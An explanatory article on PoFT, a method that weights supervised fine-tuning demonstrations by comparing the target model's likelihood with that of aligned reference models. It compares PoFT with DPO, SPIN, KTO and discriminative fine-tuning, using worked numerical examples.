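# Weighting supervised fine-tuning examples by an aligned reference model's likelihood

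## Background: learning from demonstrations and learning from preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to imitate worked examples of the behaviour its developers want. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to continue text from very large collections, much of it from the web. A model that has only been pretrained continues a question or a half-finished sentence roughly as a web page might. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, which names George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. The fine-tuned Tülu 3 405B names him, adds his dates in office and stops.

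A demonstration is a prompt paired with one response. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally weights all demonstrations equally, even though large collections contain a fair number of bad ones. Other methods learn from comparisons, which pair a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Comparisons carry information about quality that a single demonstration lacks, but someone has to make them. A few methods fall between these two approaches. They train only on demonstrations, but weight each one by comparing the probabilities that the model being trained and an already aligned model assign to it. *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Fan, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the central example, PoFT.

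### How a language model scores a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its probability for a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each taken in its place:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response "It is Canberra", and let each word count as one token. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

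| Token | Probability, given what precedes it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| is | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| Canberra | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| Whole response | 0.10 (product) | −2.303 (sum) |

The sum in the last row is the log-likelihood of the response. Logarithms turn a product of many small numbers into a sum, which is easier to handle. The sum still falls with every token, so a long response scores lower than a short one even if each of its tokens is just as probable. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of that effect. The likelihood score is this per-token mean, which here is −2.303 / 3 = −0.768, equivalent to a typical probability of about 0.46 per token.

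The cross-entropy loss on a demonstration is the same number with its sign changed. For a response of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) log p(y | x),

which comes to 0.768 in the example. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss, and so to make the demonstrated tokens more probable. The loss is the one that pretraining uses, as Lambert notes, except that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of it, so that the model learns to produce responses and not to predict what users will type.

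### Why good and bad demonstrations count the same

SFT minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. Every demonstration enters the average with the same coefficient, and its gradient (the direction in which it moves the parameters) is −(1/T) ∇ log p(y | x). No term in that expression depends on whether the response is true, relevant or well written. Fan and colleagues make this their main complaint against cross-entropy. Had the demonstration read "It is Sydney", the update would have raised the probability of "Sydney" in just the way it now raises "Canberra". (If a developer sums over tokens instead of averaging, long responses count for more, which has nothing to do with quality either.)

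Even with equal coefficients, the loss raises the model's raw score for some tokens more strongly than for others. The size of the gradient on a demonstrated token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.75 for "Canberra", which has a probability of 0.25. If the same model gives "Perth" a probability of 0.05, the factor is 0.95 for that token in the demonstration "It is Perth". The gradient is therefore largest where the demonstration is least probable under the model. A demonstration can be improbable because it contains something the model hasn't learned yet or because it is wrong, and cross-entropy does not distinguish between these cases.

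### What goes wrong in demonstrations

The plainest defect is a wrong answer. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *DONKII*, catalogued errors in three instruction datasets. One of them was Alpaca, a set of 52,000 demonstrations that its creators generated with an OpenAI model. An Alpaca response gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4, and shows its working: the sum is 34, and 34 divided by 5 is supposedly 6.4. (It is 6.8.)

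Other responses do not match their prompts. A response may give code for calculating an average when the task is to give the average itself. It may also name a bird's species when the prompt depends on a photograph or other input that a text-only model cannot have. Researchers who need a known number of mismatches create them by swapping responses between prompts. Some examples also contain corrupted text. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) lists empty outputs, merged instructions and stray control characters among the faults that a cleaned version of Alpaca repairs.

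The most common defect in demonstrations may be weak style, where a response is correct but thin, stiff or badly laid out. In *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) had 17 language experts review 6,000 Alpaca demonstrations. The experts set aside 1,088 as unsuitable for revision and found deficiencies in 46.8 per cent of the rest. Of the 2,301 responses they revised, 43.7 per cent mainly needed more depth or explanation, 24.5 per cent a rewrite for fluency, relevance or logic, and 23.3 per cent a better layout or tone. Only 6.7 per cent mainly needed a factual or arithmetical correction. The experts had to bring every deficient demonstration up to a strict standard of 95 points out of 100, so many of those they called deficient were probably no worse than mediocre.

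Newer datasets are cleaner. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used a Llama model to grade the prompts in Tulu-3-SFT-Mix and SmolTalk, two widely used open collections of roughly a million demonstrations each. The model rated more than 80 per cent of the prompts good or excellent and about 10 per cent poor or very poor. In single-turn exchanges, the poorer prompts also tended to have poorer responses.

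How much this matters depends on where the defect is. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares false targets with typing errors in the input. The accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, fell from 94.4 to 57.7 per cent when 40 per cent of its sentiment labels were flipped, but stayed at 94.2 per cent with typing errors in the input at the same rate. The typing errors were never in the text the model learned to produce, so the comparison is little evidence about the effect of corrupted responses. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) tested wrong answers and found that even 10 per cent of incorrect data sharply reduced both performance and safety compared with the base GPT-4o. Lambert is less concerned, and holds that models can recover from some noise if further training stages follow SFT. The two views are compatible, but Lambert's is reassuring only for developers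 who plan further stages.

Repairing demonstrations by hand is slow. The review that Liu and colleagues organised took 129 person-days to cover 6,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations. At that rate, the whole set would take about 1,100 person-days.

### Learning from pairs

Methods that learn from comparisons mostly rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two items. Each item i has a positive strength λᵢ, and the probability that i wins against j is

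P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, λᵢ = exp(rᵢ), the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. The items are usually two responses to one prompt, but the formula does not require this, and PoFT compares two models instead.

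Direct preference optimization (DPO), the work of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, applies this formula to a language model. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model on the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. DPO trains on the pairs directly. For a prompt x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, its loss is

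L = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of it from before DPO began, and β is a constant that controls how far p can move from p₀. Each logarithm measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of a response, and β times that amount is the response's Bradley-Terry score. At the first step p equals p₀, so both scores are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The loss then falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues call p₀ the reference model. It is used to limit how far p drifts, whereas a reference model in PoFT is the point of comparison for a single demonstration.

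A gradient step on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. It scales both changes by σ(r⁻ − r⁺), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of y⁺ and y⁻. This factor is close to 1 when the model scores y⁻ far above y⁺, and close to 0 when it scores y⁺ far above y⁻. DPO therefore has its own example weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without it.

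### What a pair adds, and what it costs

Plain SFT on preferred responses can also make worse responses more likely. In *ORPO* (2024), Hong, Lee and Thorne fine-tuned the small model OPT-350M on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of chosen and rejected responses. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, and sometimes ended up higher. The model had learned what dialogue looks like in general, and the cross-entropy loss contains no penalty for the rejected responses.

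Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives a simpler example. Two responses explain gradient descent correctly, one in the two sentences the user wanted and the other in a page of derivation. A demonstration can show the short answer, but only a preference pair records that it is better than that particular long one. However, if the chosen response is also friendlier and more accurate, the label doesn't show which difference decided the choice. The chosen response may also contain an error if the alternative was worse.

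Developers typically collect preference pairs by sampling two responses per prompt from a model trained with SFT and having a person pick the better one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes large, high-quality preference data as expensive and slow to gather. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, write that hiring human labellers costs too much for most researchers. Lambert mentions data budgets of US$100,000 to US$1 million, which open groups could not afford.

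Cost alone is a weaker reason for avoiding preference pairs than it used to be. A single judgement is often easier to obtain than a single expert demonstration, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. The expense comes from having to build a second dataset when the demonstrations already exist, and it has fallen because language models now do much of the judging. Lambert reports that these synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic work, although the leading laboratories still guard their human data. A judge model does, however, introduce its own biases into the labels.

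### What "aligned" means here

In much of the literature, an aligned model is one that acts as people intend, and Jiang and colleagues use the word in that sense. Fan and colleagues use it more narrowly, for the ability to follow instructions. For these methods, an aligned model is one that developers have already tuned to follow instructions. Such a model may still give wrong answers. Zephyr-7B-sft-full, one of the three aligned models in Fan and colleagues' experiments, is the pretrained model Mistral-7B after SFT on a dialogue dataset called UltraChat200k, and it solves 34.6 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. An aligned model in this sense may also be unsafe, since Hong and colleagues observe that models that follow instructions may still produce harmful or unethical text.

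Such a model is a convenient judge because it can compute a likelihood score for any existing demonstration without generating text or involving an annotator. Some evidence also suggests that likelihood tracks quality. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked demonstrations by the average probability that a model gave their tokens during training, and checked whether the known errors ranked lowest. On artificial errors, the best ranking reached an average precision of 84 per cent, where chance would give 50. On real errors in Alpaca, it reached 55 per cent, only slightly better than the 45 expected by chance. These models were still being trained on the flawed data, and an aligned model from outside might do better.

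The aligned model might also be confidently wrong. If the model in the Canberra example gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.50, then "It is Sydney" has a likelihood score of −0.54, higher than the correct response's −0.77. The weighting methods don't need preference pairs, but they carry this risk, and their success depends on how often an aligned model's likelihood can substitute for the missing comparison.

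## The objective: preferring one model to another on the same example

PoFT compares the target model, which is being trained, with one or more frozen reference models that are already aligned. On every demonstration, Fan and colleagues train the target model to assign the demonstrated response a higher likelihood than the reference models do.

### Deriving the loss

The target model's likelihood score for a response y to a prompt x is

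r_target = (1/T₀) log p(y | x),

where T₀ is the number of tokens into which the target model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) divides y. Each of the M reference models has a score of the same kind, r_j = (1/T_j) log p_j(y | x), and r_ref is the mean of these M scores. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two numbers into a probability that the target model wins:

P(target beats references | x, y) = exp(r_target) / (exp(r_target) + exp(r_ref)) = σ(r_target − r_ref).

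The exponential of a likelihood score is the typical probability per token, q, so the formula can be written as q_target / (q_target + q_ref). This is Bradley and Terry's original ratio of strengths.

A loss also needs a result for the model to fit. If the target model ought to win a share s of the contests, the usual loss for a two-way classification is −s log P − (1 − s) log(1 − P). Fan and colleagues set s to 1 for every demonstration. The second term vanishes, which leaves

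L = −log σ(r_target − r_ref),

averaged over the dataset. In the Canberra example the target model's score was −0.768. Suppose three reference models score the same response at −0.3, −0.5 and −0.7, so that r_ref is −0.5. The target model then wins with probability 0.433 and the loss is 0.836. If training raises its score to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.693, and at −0.2 it is 0.554.

Since a model's cross-entropy loss is its likelihood score with the sign changed, the same objective has a second form:

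L = log(1 + exp(L_target − L_ref)),

where L_target and L_ref are the cross-entropy losses of the two sides. This form makes the relation to SFT plain. The PoFT loss always rises and falls with the target model's own cross-entropy, so on a single demonstration taken alone the two methods want the same thing, a probability of 1. They differ only in how they trade one demonstration against another.

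### Models as the competitors

Fan and colleagues stress that they rank models rather than data, and for this reason they class PoFT as a form of SFT. The algebra of the Bradley-Terry model allows comparisons between two language models as well as between two responses. *ASFT* (2024) introduces the Bradley-Terry model as a way to predict contests between individuals or teams.

The usual justification for the formula does not apply to PoFT, though. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by modeling a person who chooses between two options and perceives the reward of each with some random error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the formula gives how often the person picks each option. In PoFT nobody chooses, and there are no results from which to estimate anything, so the formula supplies only the shape of the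 loss.

DPO's theory doesn't carry over either. In DPO the reward of a response is

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, far too many to compute. DPO works because Z(x) depends only on the prompt. As Zeng and colleagues show, it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and this is what links the trained model to the reward behind people's choices. PoFT has no hidden reward to recover, because Fan and colleagues simply define the reward as the likelihood score.

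In PoFT, both sides of the comparison score the same text, so whatever makes a response hard for any model to predict, such as a rare surname or a long number, lowers both scores. Subtracting one score from the other does cancel part of this effect. A filter that used only the reference model's likelihood would treat some of this difficulty as poor quality.

### Winning on bad data

Fan and colleagues' most puzzling premise is that the target model should be preferred to the reference models on every demonstration, regardless of quality. The loss therefore rewards the target model for giving a scrambled response a higher probability than the reference models do, even though Fan and colleagues also want bad demonstrations to count for less.

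The two aims are compatible because the reference models set a different threshold for each demonstration. Suppose the reference models score a good response at −0.5 and a bad one at −3.0, while the target model currently scores both at −1.0.

| | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Target score | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Cross-entropy loss now | 1.000 | 1.000 |
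| PoFT loss now | 0.974 | 0.127 |
| PoFT loss if the target model's probability reached 1 | 0.474 | 0.049 |
| PoFT loss that training can still remove | 0.500 | 0.078 |

Training can lower the cross-entropy loss as much on the bad response as on the good one. With PoFT, the possible reduction is about six times larger on the good response, because the target model already assigns the bad one a higher likelihood than the reference model does.

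This matters when demonstrations conflict, since a model cannot make every response probable at once. Suppose half the demonstrations for a prompt answer "Canberra" and half "Sydney", each answer is a single token, and the target model can divide its probability between them freely. SFT ends at 0.50 for each. If the reference model gives "Canberra" 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.05, the PoFT loss is lowest when the target model gives "Canberra" 0.76. This is between the 50 per cent share "Canberra" has in the data and the roughly 95 per cent share it has of the reference model's probability for the two answers. If the reference model's two probabilities are swapped, the target model gives the correct answer only 0.24, compared with 0.50 under SFT.

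When the target and reference scores are equal, however, the loss is 0.693 and the example weight is 0.5, whether both scores are high or low. A low reference score therefore reduces a demonstration's influence only if the target model scores the demonstration higher than the reference models do. If the target model scores a bad response at −5.0 and the reference models score it at −3.0, PoFT trains the target model towards that response at nearly the full strength of SFT.

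Nor can the target model always win by much. Its typical probability per token is at most 1, so its chance of winning is at most 1 / (1 + q_ref). That is 0.62 for the good response in the table and 0.95 for the bad one. A label of 1 is thus out of reach on exactly the demonstrations that the reference models rate most highly, and it is better to read it as a direction for training than as a belief about which model is better. (Where the noisy examples are known, Fan and colleagues also tried a variant that reverses the preference on them.)

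### Likelihood as the reward

Fan and colleagues cite *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a method that trains on pairs of responses, for the mean log-probability. Meng and colleagues chose the mean because it is close to the quantity that guides a model when it generates text, and because a sum favours short responses. When they removed the division by length, their models tended to write longer and worse text.

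The second reason doesn't apply to PoFT in that form, because both sides score the same response. Length still affects the size of the gap, however. If the target model scores 0.1 higher per token over a response of 300 tokens, the difference between the sums is 30, and the sigmoid of 30 is practically 1. With sums, nearly every long demonstration would count fully or not at all. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, describes a related effect in DPO, where the margin between two summed rewards grows with the number of tokens.

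After dividing by length, other developers scale the difference up again. *Limite 1B* multiplies it by 5, and Meng and colleagues recommend a factor between 2.0 and 2.5. PoFT has no such factor, so a lead of 0.3 per token gives the target model a winning probability of 0.57, where a factor of 5 would give 0.82. PoFT therefore distinguishes only slightly between examples unless the likelihood scores differ a good deal.

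The derivation does not show that likelihood tracks quality. Fan and colleagues assume that aligned models can identify which data contribute to good training, an assumption inspired by earlier work by Ngo and others on filtering harmful text by likelihood. Results from Meng and colleagues cast doubt on it. After DPO training, their models gave the better response the higher mean log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. DPO's loss depends only on how the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities has changed since training began, and a change in favour of the better response need not be large enough to make its log-probability the higher one. Even a model aligned by training on preferences can therefore have likelihoods that rank responses poorly.

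The finding is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks, because both responses in such a pair are usually fluent and on topic. The premise is most plausible for gross defects, such as a scrambled response or one that belongs to another prompt, which should be much easier to detect by likelihood. Weber-Genzel and colleagues likewise found that likelihood rankings detected artificial errors well but real ones hardly at all.

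The last premise concerns averaging several reference models. Averaging their log-probabilities is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities, so one low score pulls the result down sharply. For example, typical probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.01 combine to 0.15, although their ordinary average is 0.40.

### Models with different tokenizers

The target model and a reference model may split the same text into different tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a model with a smaller vocabulary will usually need more tokens for the same sentence. The tokens then do not line up, so one cannot compare the two models token by token. The likelihood score avoids this problem because each model scores the response in its own tokens, and the comparison uses only the two averages.

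Length normalisation corrects the mismatch only roughly, though Fan and colleagues write that it does so effectively. Suppose the target model's tokenizer splits "It is Canberra" into three tokens, while the reference model's produces four because it splits the city's name in two. If both models give the whole response a probability of 0.10, the log-likelihood is −2.303 for each. The target model's score is −2.303 / 3 = −0.768 and the reference model's is −2.303 / 4 = −0.576. The formula then prefers the target model with probability 0.45, even though both models assign the response the same probability. The model with the finer tokenizer scores higher because its log-likelihood is divided by more tokens. Dividing both totals by a common unit, such as the number of characters, would remove this bias and still keep the scores on a manageable scale.

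### Computing the reference scores

To score a demonstration, the reference model reads the prompt and the response together in a single pass, which yields a probability for each token. The developer keeps the values for the response and discards those for the prompt. *InSPO* (2025), a paper on preference training, gives the usual recipe:

r = Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ,

where mₜ is 1 for a token that should count and 0 for any other. The denominator has to count only the tokens that remain, or the padding that fills out a batch would dilute the score. Developers may also leave out the marker that ends a response.

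The reference models are frozen and the demonstrations do not change, so r_ref is constant for each example. A developer can compute it once, before training, and store it with the example. OpenHermes, one of the datasets Fan and colleagues used, has 240,000 demonstrations, so scoring it with three reference models takes 720,000 forward passes and produces 240,000 averages to store. Training in their experiments ran for three to four epochs (full passes through the data), and a developer can reuse the stored scores in each one. The three reference models, which have about 21 billion parameters in total, do not need to be in memory during training, and each training step takes about as much compute as a step of SFT.

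The stored scores are valid only for the text that was scored. If the training program truncates responses at 2,048 tokens, for example, the reference models should score the truncated text.

### Other ways to avoid preference pairs

PoFT is one of several methods that need no human preference pairs. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimization, inspired by the two psychologists' theory of gains and losses. Discriminative fine-tuning comes from *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (2025).

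| Method | What the loss compares | Data it needs | Where negatives come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoFT | Two sides' scores for one response: target model and reference models | Demonstrations, and at least one aligned model | It has none |
| SPIN | The demonstrated response and a generated one | Demonstrations, and a model that has already had SFT | The target model's previous version, which writes new ones each round |
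| KTO | The change in one response's log-probability and an average change | Single responses with a label, desirable or undesirable | Responses with the label "undesirable" |
| Discriminative fine-tuning | The demonstrated response and several generated ones | Demonstrations | The base model, which writes them before training |

SPIN works in rounds. The current model, p_t, writes a response y′ to each prompt in the dataset. Training then minimises

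L = −log σ( λ log [p(y | x) / p_t(y | x)] − λ log [p(y′ | x) / p_t(y′ | x)] ),

where y is the demonstration and λ is a constant. This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. The trained model becomes p_t for the next round. Chen and colleagues began with Zephyr-7B-sft-full, which Fan and colleagues later used as a reference model, and 50,000 prompts from its own training data. Over four rounds its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks, rose from 58.14 to 63.16.

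Chen and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the process stops only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations. SPIN therefore treats the demonstrations as the standard of quality, which they acknowledge limits how good the model can become. Bad demonstrations can also make the model worse. If the demonstration reads "It is Sydney" and the model writes "It is Canberra", SPIN raises the probability of the wrong answer and lowers that of the right one. PoFT also raises the probability of "It is Sydney", but its effect weakens once the target model scores that answer much higher than the reference models do.

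KTO gets its information about quality from labels. It starts from the same log-ratio as DPO, r = log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)], where p₀ is again a frozen model. The value of a desirable response is σ(β(r − z₀)), that of an undesirable one is σ(β(z₀ − r)), and training raises both. Ethayarajh and colleagues call z₀ the reference point. Unlike PoFT's reference models, it is a single number shared by all examples in a small batch, so it doesn't measure the quality of any individual response. It estimates the average log-ratio over responses that the model itself would write. Since generating those is slow, Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt with another prompt's response, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative result with zero.

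The labels don't have to come in pairs. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72 per cent, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set of pairs. Such labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons, but an ordinary set of demonstrations doesn't include them.

KTO and PoFT also treat hard examples in opposite ways. KTO's loss flattens at both ends, so an example loses its influence when its log-ratio is very high or very low. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful because a desirable response with a very low log-ratio may be mislabelled, though they concede that KTO could also ignore examples that are difficult but necessary. PoFT's loss contains the logarithm of the sigmoid, which flattens only when the target model's likelihood is far above the reference model's. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried that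 shape in KTO, its score fell by 11.0 points on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 9.4 on the reasoning benchmark BBH. The test used a different loss and labelled data, so it doesn't show that PoFT would gain from KTO's shape, but it is a reason to try that shape in PoFT.

Discriminative fine-tuning resembles SPIN but sets each demonstration against several negatives at once. Its cheaper variant uses the likelihood score s, the same quantity as in PoFT, and minimises

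L = −s(y) + κ log [ (1/m) Σ exp(s(y′ₖ) / κ) ],

where y′₁ to y′ₘ are responses from the base model and κ is a constant. The second term concentrates on whichever negatives the target model currently finds most probable. In one experiment the base model wrote its negatives under the instruction "You are an unhelpful assistant", which makes it likelier that they really are worse than the demonstration. The demonstrations were the preferred responses from a preference dataset, without the rejected ones. Mistral-7B averaged 62.84 over seven benchmarks with the full method and 62.56 with the cheaper one, against 61.79 for SFT. SPIN reached only 57.80 in the same comparison, where it had to start from the base model and not from one that had already had SFT.

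These demonstrations were good, so the experiment does not test how discriminative fine-tuning performs on bad data. The instruction to be unhelpful partly protects against penalising correct answers, but no part of the loss reduces the influence of a wrong demonstration.

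## How the weight behaves during training

PoFT reduces the influence of some demonstrations through a factor in the gradient of its loss. On a single demonstration the loss is −log σ(z), where z = r_target − r_ref. Its derivative with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)), which equals −σ(−z). The reference scores are constants, so only r_target changes with the model's parameters, and the chain rule gives

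∇L_PoFT = σ(r_ref − r_target) · [ −(1/T₀) ∇ log p(y | x) ].

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy gradient. The factor in front of it is the example weight,

τ = σ(r_ref − r_target) = q_ref / (q_ref + q_target),

where q_ref and q_target are the two sides' typical probabilities per token. Fan and colleagues give the second form. In a middle line of their appendix the letter τ also stands for q_ref alone, which makes the derivation confusing; from this point on it always means the whole ratio.

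The weight is 1 minus the probability that the target model wins the comparison. It lies between 0 and 1, so PoFT's gradient on any one demonstration has the same direction as SFT's but is smaller.

The weight τ depends only on the gap between the reference and target scores. Fan and colleagues interpret τ as responding to quality, and call PoFT a soft filtering approach, because a higher reference score gives a larger weight. This holds when the target score is fixed, but a response that is hard to predict usually lowers both scores. τ is well above 0.5 only when the reference models predict a response much better than the target model does. For example, a reference score of −0.7 and a target score of −3.0 give a τ of 0.91. An answer in a typical assistant style might have such a gap, since instruction tuning has made that style familiar to the reference models and a pretrained model has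 seen less of it.

### A clean and a noisy demonstration

In this invented example, the reference models score a clean demonstration at −0.7 and a noisy one at −4.0. Before training, the target model's scores are close to theirs. Later, it has partly learned both demonstrations.

| | Reference score | Target score | τ | Pull on each token, SFT | Pull on each token, PoFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
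| Clean, at the start | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Clean, later | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Noisy, at the start | −4.0 | −3.8 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Noisy, later | −4.0 | −1.5 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.06 |

At the start of training, the weights are similar, at 0.45 for the noisy demonstration and 0.57 for the other. Later they are 0.08 and 0.45. The noisy demonstration's weight falls because the target model now gives it a much higher likelihood than the reference models do. PoFT therefore mainly limits memorisation of data to which the reference models assign low likelihood, and only slightly filters out bad data from the start.

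The last two columns include the factor 1 − p, which makes cross-entropy pull hardest on improbable tokens. They assume that every token has the typical probability and omit the division by length. Under SFT, the noisy demonstration pulls harder than the clean one at both stages. Under PoFT, it still pulls slightly harder at the start, 0.44 against 0.36, because the small difference in τ does not offset the difference in 1 − p. By the later stage, the clean demonstration pulls three times as hard as the noisy one.

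A weight that restrains learning late in training is most useful if models memorise noise late, and there is evidence that small networks do. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of them with a wrong sum. By step 4,000 the model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted problems, although it had never seen their correct sums. It began to reproduce the wrong sums only after step 5,000. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports the same order in simpler networks with far more noise. At epoch 5, the network gave the true label for 96 per cent of the corrupted samples when 20 per cent of the labels were corrupted, and for 83 per cent when 80 per cent were. Memorisation began around epochs 10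 to 12, and after 200 epochs the networks had memorised 96 to 98 per cent of the false labels.

Networks don't always fit clean labels before noisy ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that two-layer networks learning modular arithmetic fitted the noisy labels slightly faster in the first epochs, and saw the same with a three-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They computed each training step from the entire dataset, and suggest that a noisy label can then supply a larger training signal than a clean one. Developers fine-tune language models in small batches, and a pretrained model can often give a sensible answer before fine-tuning starts, so models in PoFT's setting seem more likely to fit noisy labels late. However, these experiments didn't directly measure either order on models of PoFT's size.

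PoFT also depends less than early stopping does on whether the model learns clean data before noise. Early stopping doesn't help if the model memorises noise first. The weight τ depends on the scores rather than the number of steps, so it falls whenever the target model's score on a demonstration rises well above the reference score. Until then, the model learns the noise at about half strength or more.

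### Slower, but not prevented

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the weight slows memorisation. Suppose SFT raises the score of a demonstration at a steady rate. With the same step size, PoFT needs 1/τ times as long for each small gain, where 1/τ = 1 + exp(r_target − r_ref). Adding up these times shows that the noisy demonstration takes 5.8 times as long under PoFT as under SFT to go from −3.8 to −1.5. The clean one takes 2.0 times as long to go from −1.0 to −0.5. Raising the noisy demonstration from −3.8 to −0.1, where the model has practically memorised it, takes 14 times as long.

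The weight τ never reaches zero, because q_target cannot exceed 1 and so τ cannot fall below q_ref / (1 + q_ref). This lower bound is 0.33 for the clean demonstration and 0.018 for the noisy one. If no two demonstrations conflict, a large enough model with enough training will therefore memorise both the clean and the noisy demonstration.

Research on fixed weights supports this. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting examples affects deep networks early in training, but that the effect fades over successive epochs if the network can separate its training data. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on two common and two rare classes of digits. The network told the rare classes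 apart only at about step 183 with equal weights, but made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70 when the rare classes had larger weights. In their simplified mathematical model, training reaches the same end state with either weighting, and the weights change only how fast the network learns each distinction.

Their weights correct for class size and do not change during training, so neither result applies directly to PoFT. But a weight that shrinks without reaching zero also changes how fast the model learns from a demonstration, not where that demonstration's loss is lowest. PoFT's advantage on such data therefore depends on stopping training in time. Most of Fan and colleagues' runs were short, and their learning rate followed a cosine decay after warm-up, so some of the weight's slowing effect came when the steps were already getting smaller.

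### Why relative weights matter

With plain gradient descent, a weight near 0.5 on every demonstration would make PoFT learn at about half the speed of SFT. But most developers fine-tune language models with Adam or one of its variants, which largely cancel a uniform scaling of the gradient.

Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). It moves the parameter by an amount proportional to m / √v. Multiplying every gradient by a constant c multiplies both m and √v by c, so the step stays the same. A uniform weight of 0.5 therefore has no effect, apart from a tiny constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

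The remaining effect is on the weight of one demonstration relative to others. Suppose 20 per cent of a dataset resembles the noisy demonstration above and the rest resembles the clean one. The noisy part holds 20 per cent of the total weight under SFT, but under PoFT it holds 16 per cent at the start and 4 per cent later. Over the same period, the average weight under PoFT falls from 0.55 to 0.38, but Adam can make up for most of this decline if it is gradual. At Kingma and Ba's recommended settings, Adam averages the squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps, so it can adjust to a decline that takes many thousands of steps. A sudden fall would make the updates smaller for a time.

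So the clean demonstrations gain influence. At the later stage, each has 1.2 times the average weight, while SFT would give it the average. The cancellation also makes it fairer to compare PoFT with SFT at the same learning rate, since with plain gradient descent any difference between them might come from PoFT's smaller steps.

### A constant in place of the reference models

The weight falls as the target score rises, and it also depends on a quality signal from the reference models. Replacing r_ref with the same constant c for every demonstration separates these two effects. The weight becomes σ(c − r_target), which still falls as the target model learns but no longer reflects which demonstrations are likely under an aligned model.

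Here c = −1.36, the average reference score in the dataset with 20 per cent noise. The table also includes the opposite case, a weight equal to q_ref, with a quality signal but no brake. All rows use the same target scores as before, although in practice each method would produce somewhat different ones.

| Weight | Clean, start → later | Noisy, start → later | Noisy part's share of the total weight |
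|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 20% → 20% |
| Constant reference | 0.41 → 0.30 | 0.92 → 0.53 | 36% → 31% |
| Reference probability alone | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 1% → 1% |
| PoFT | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.45 → 0.08 | 16% → 4% |

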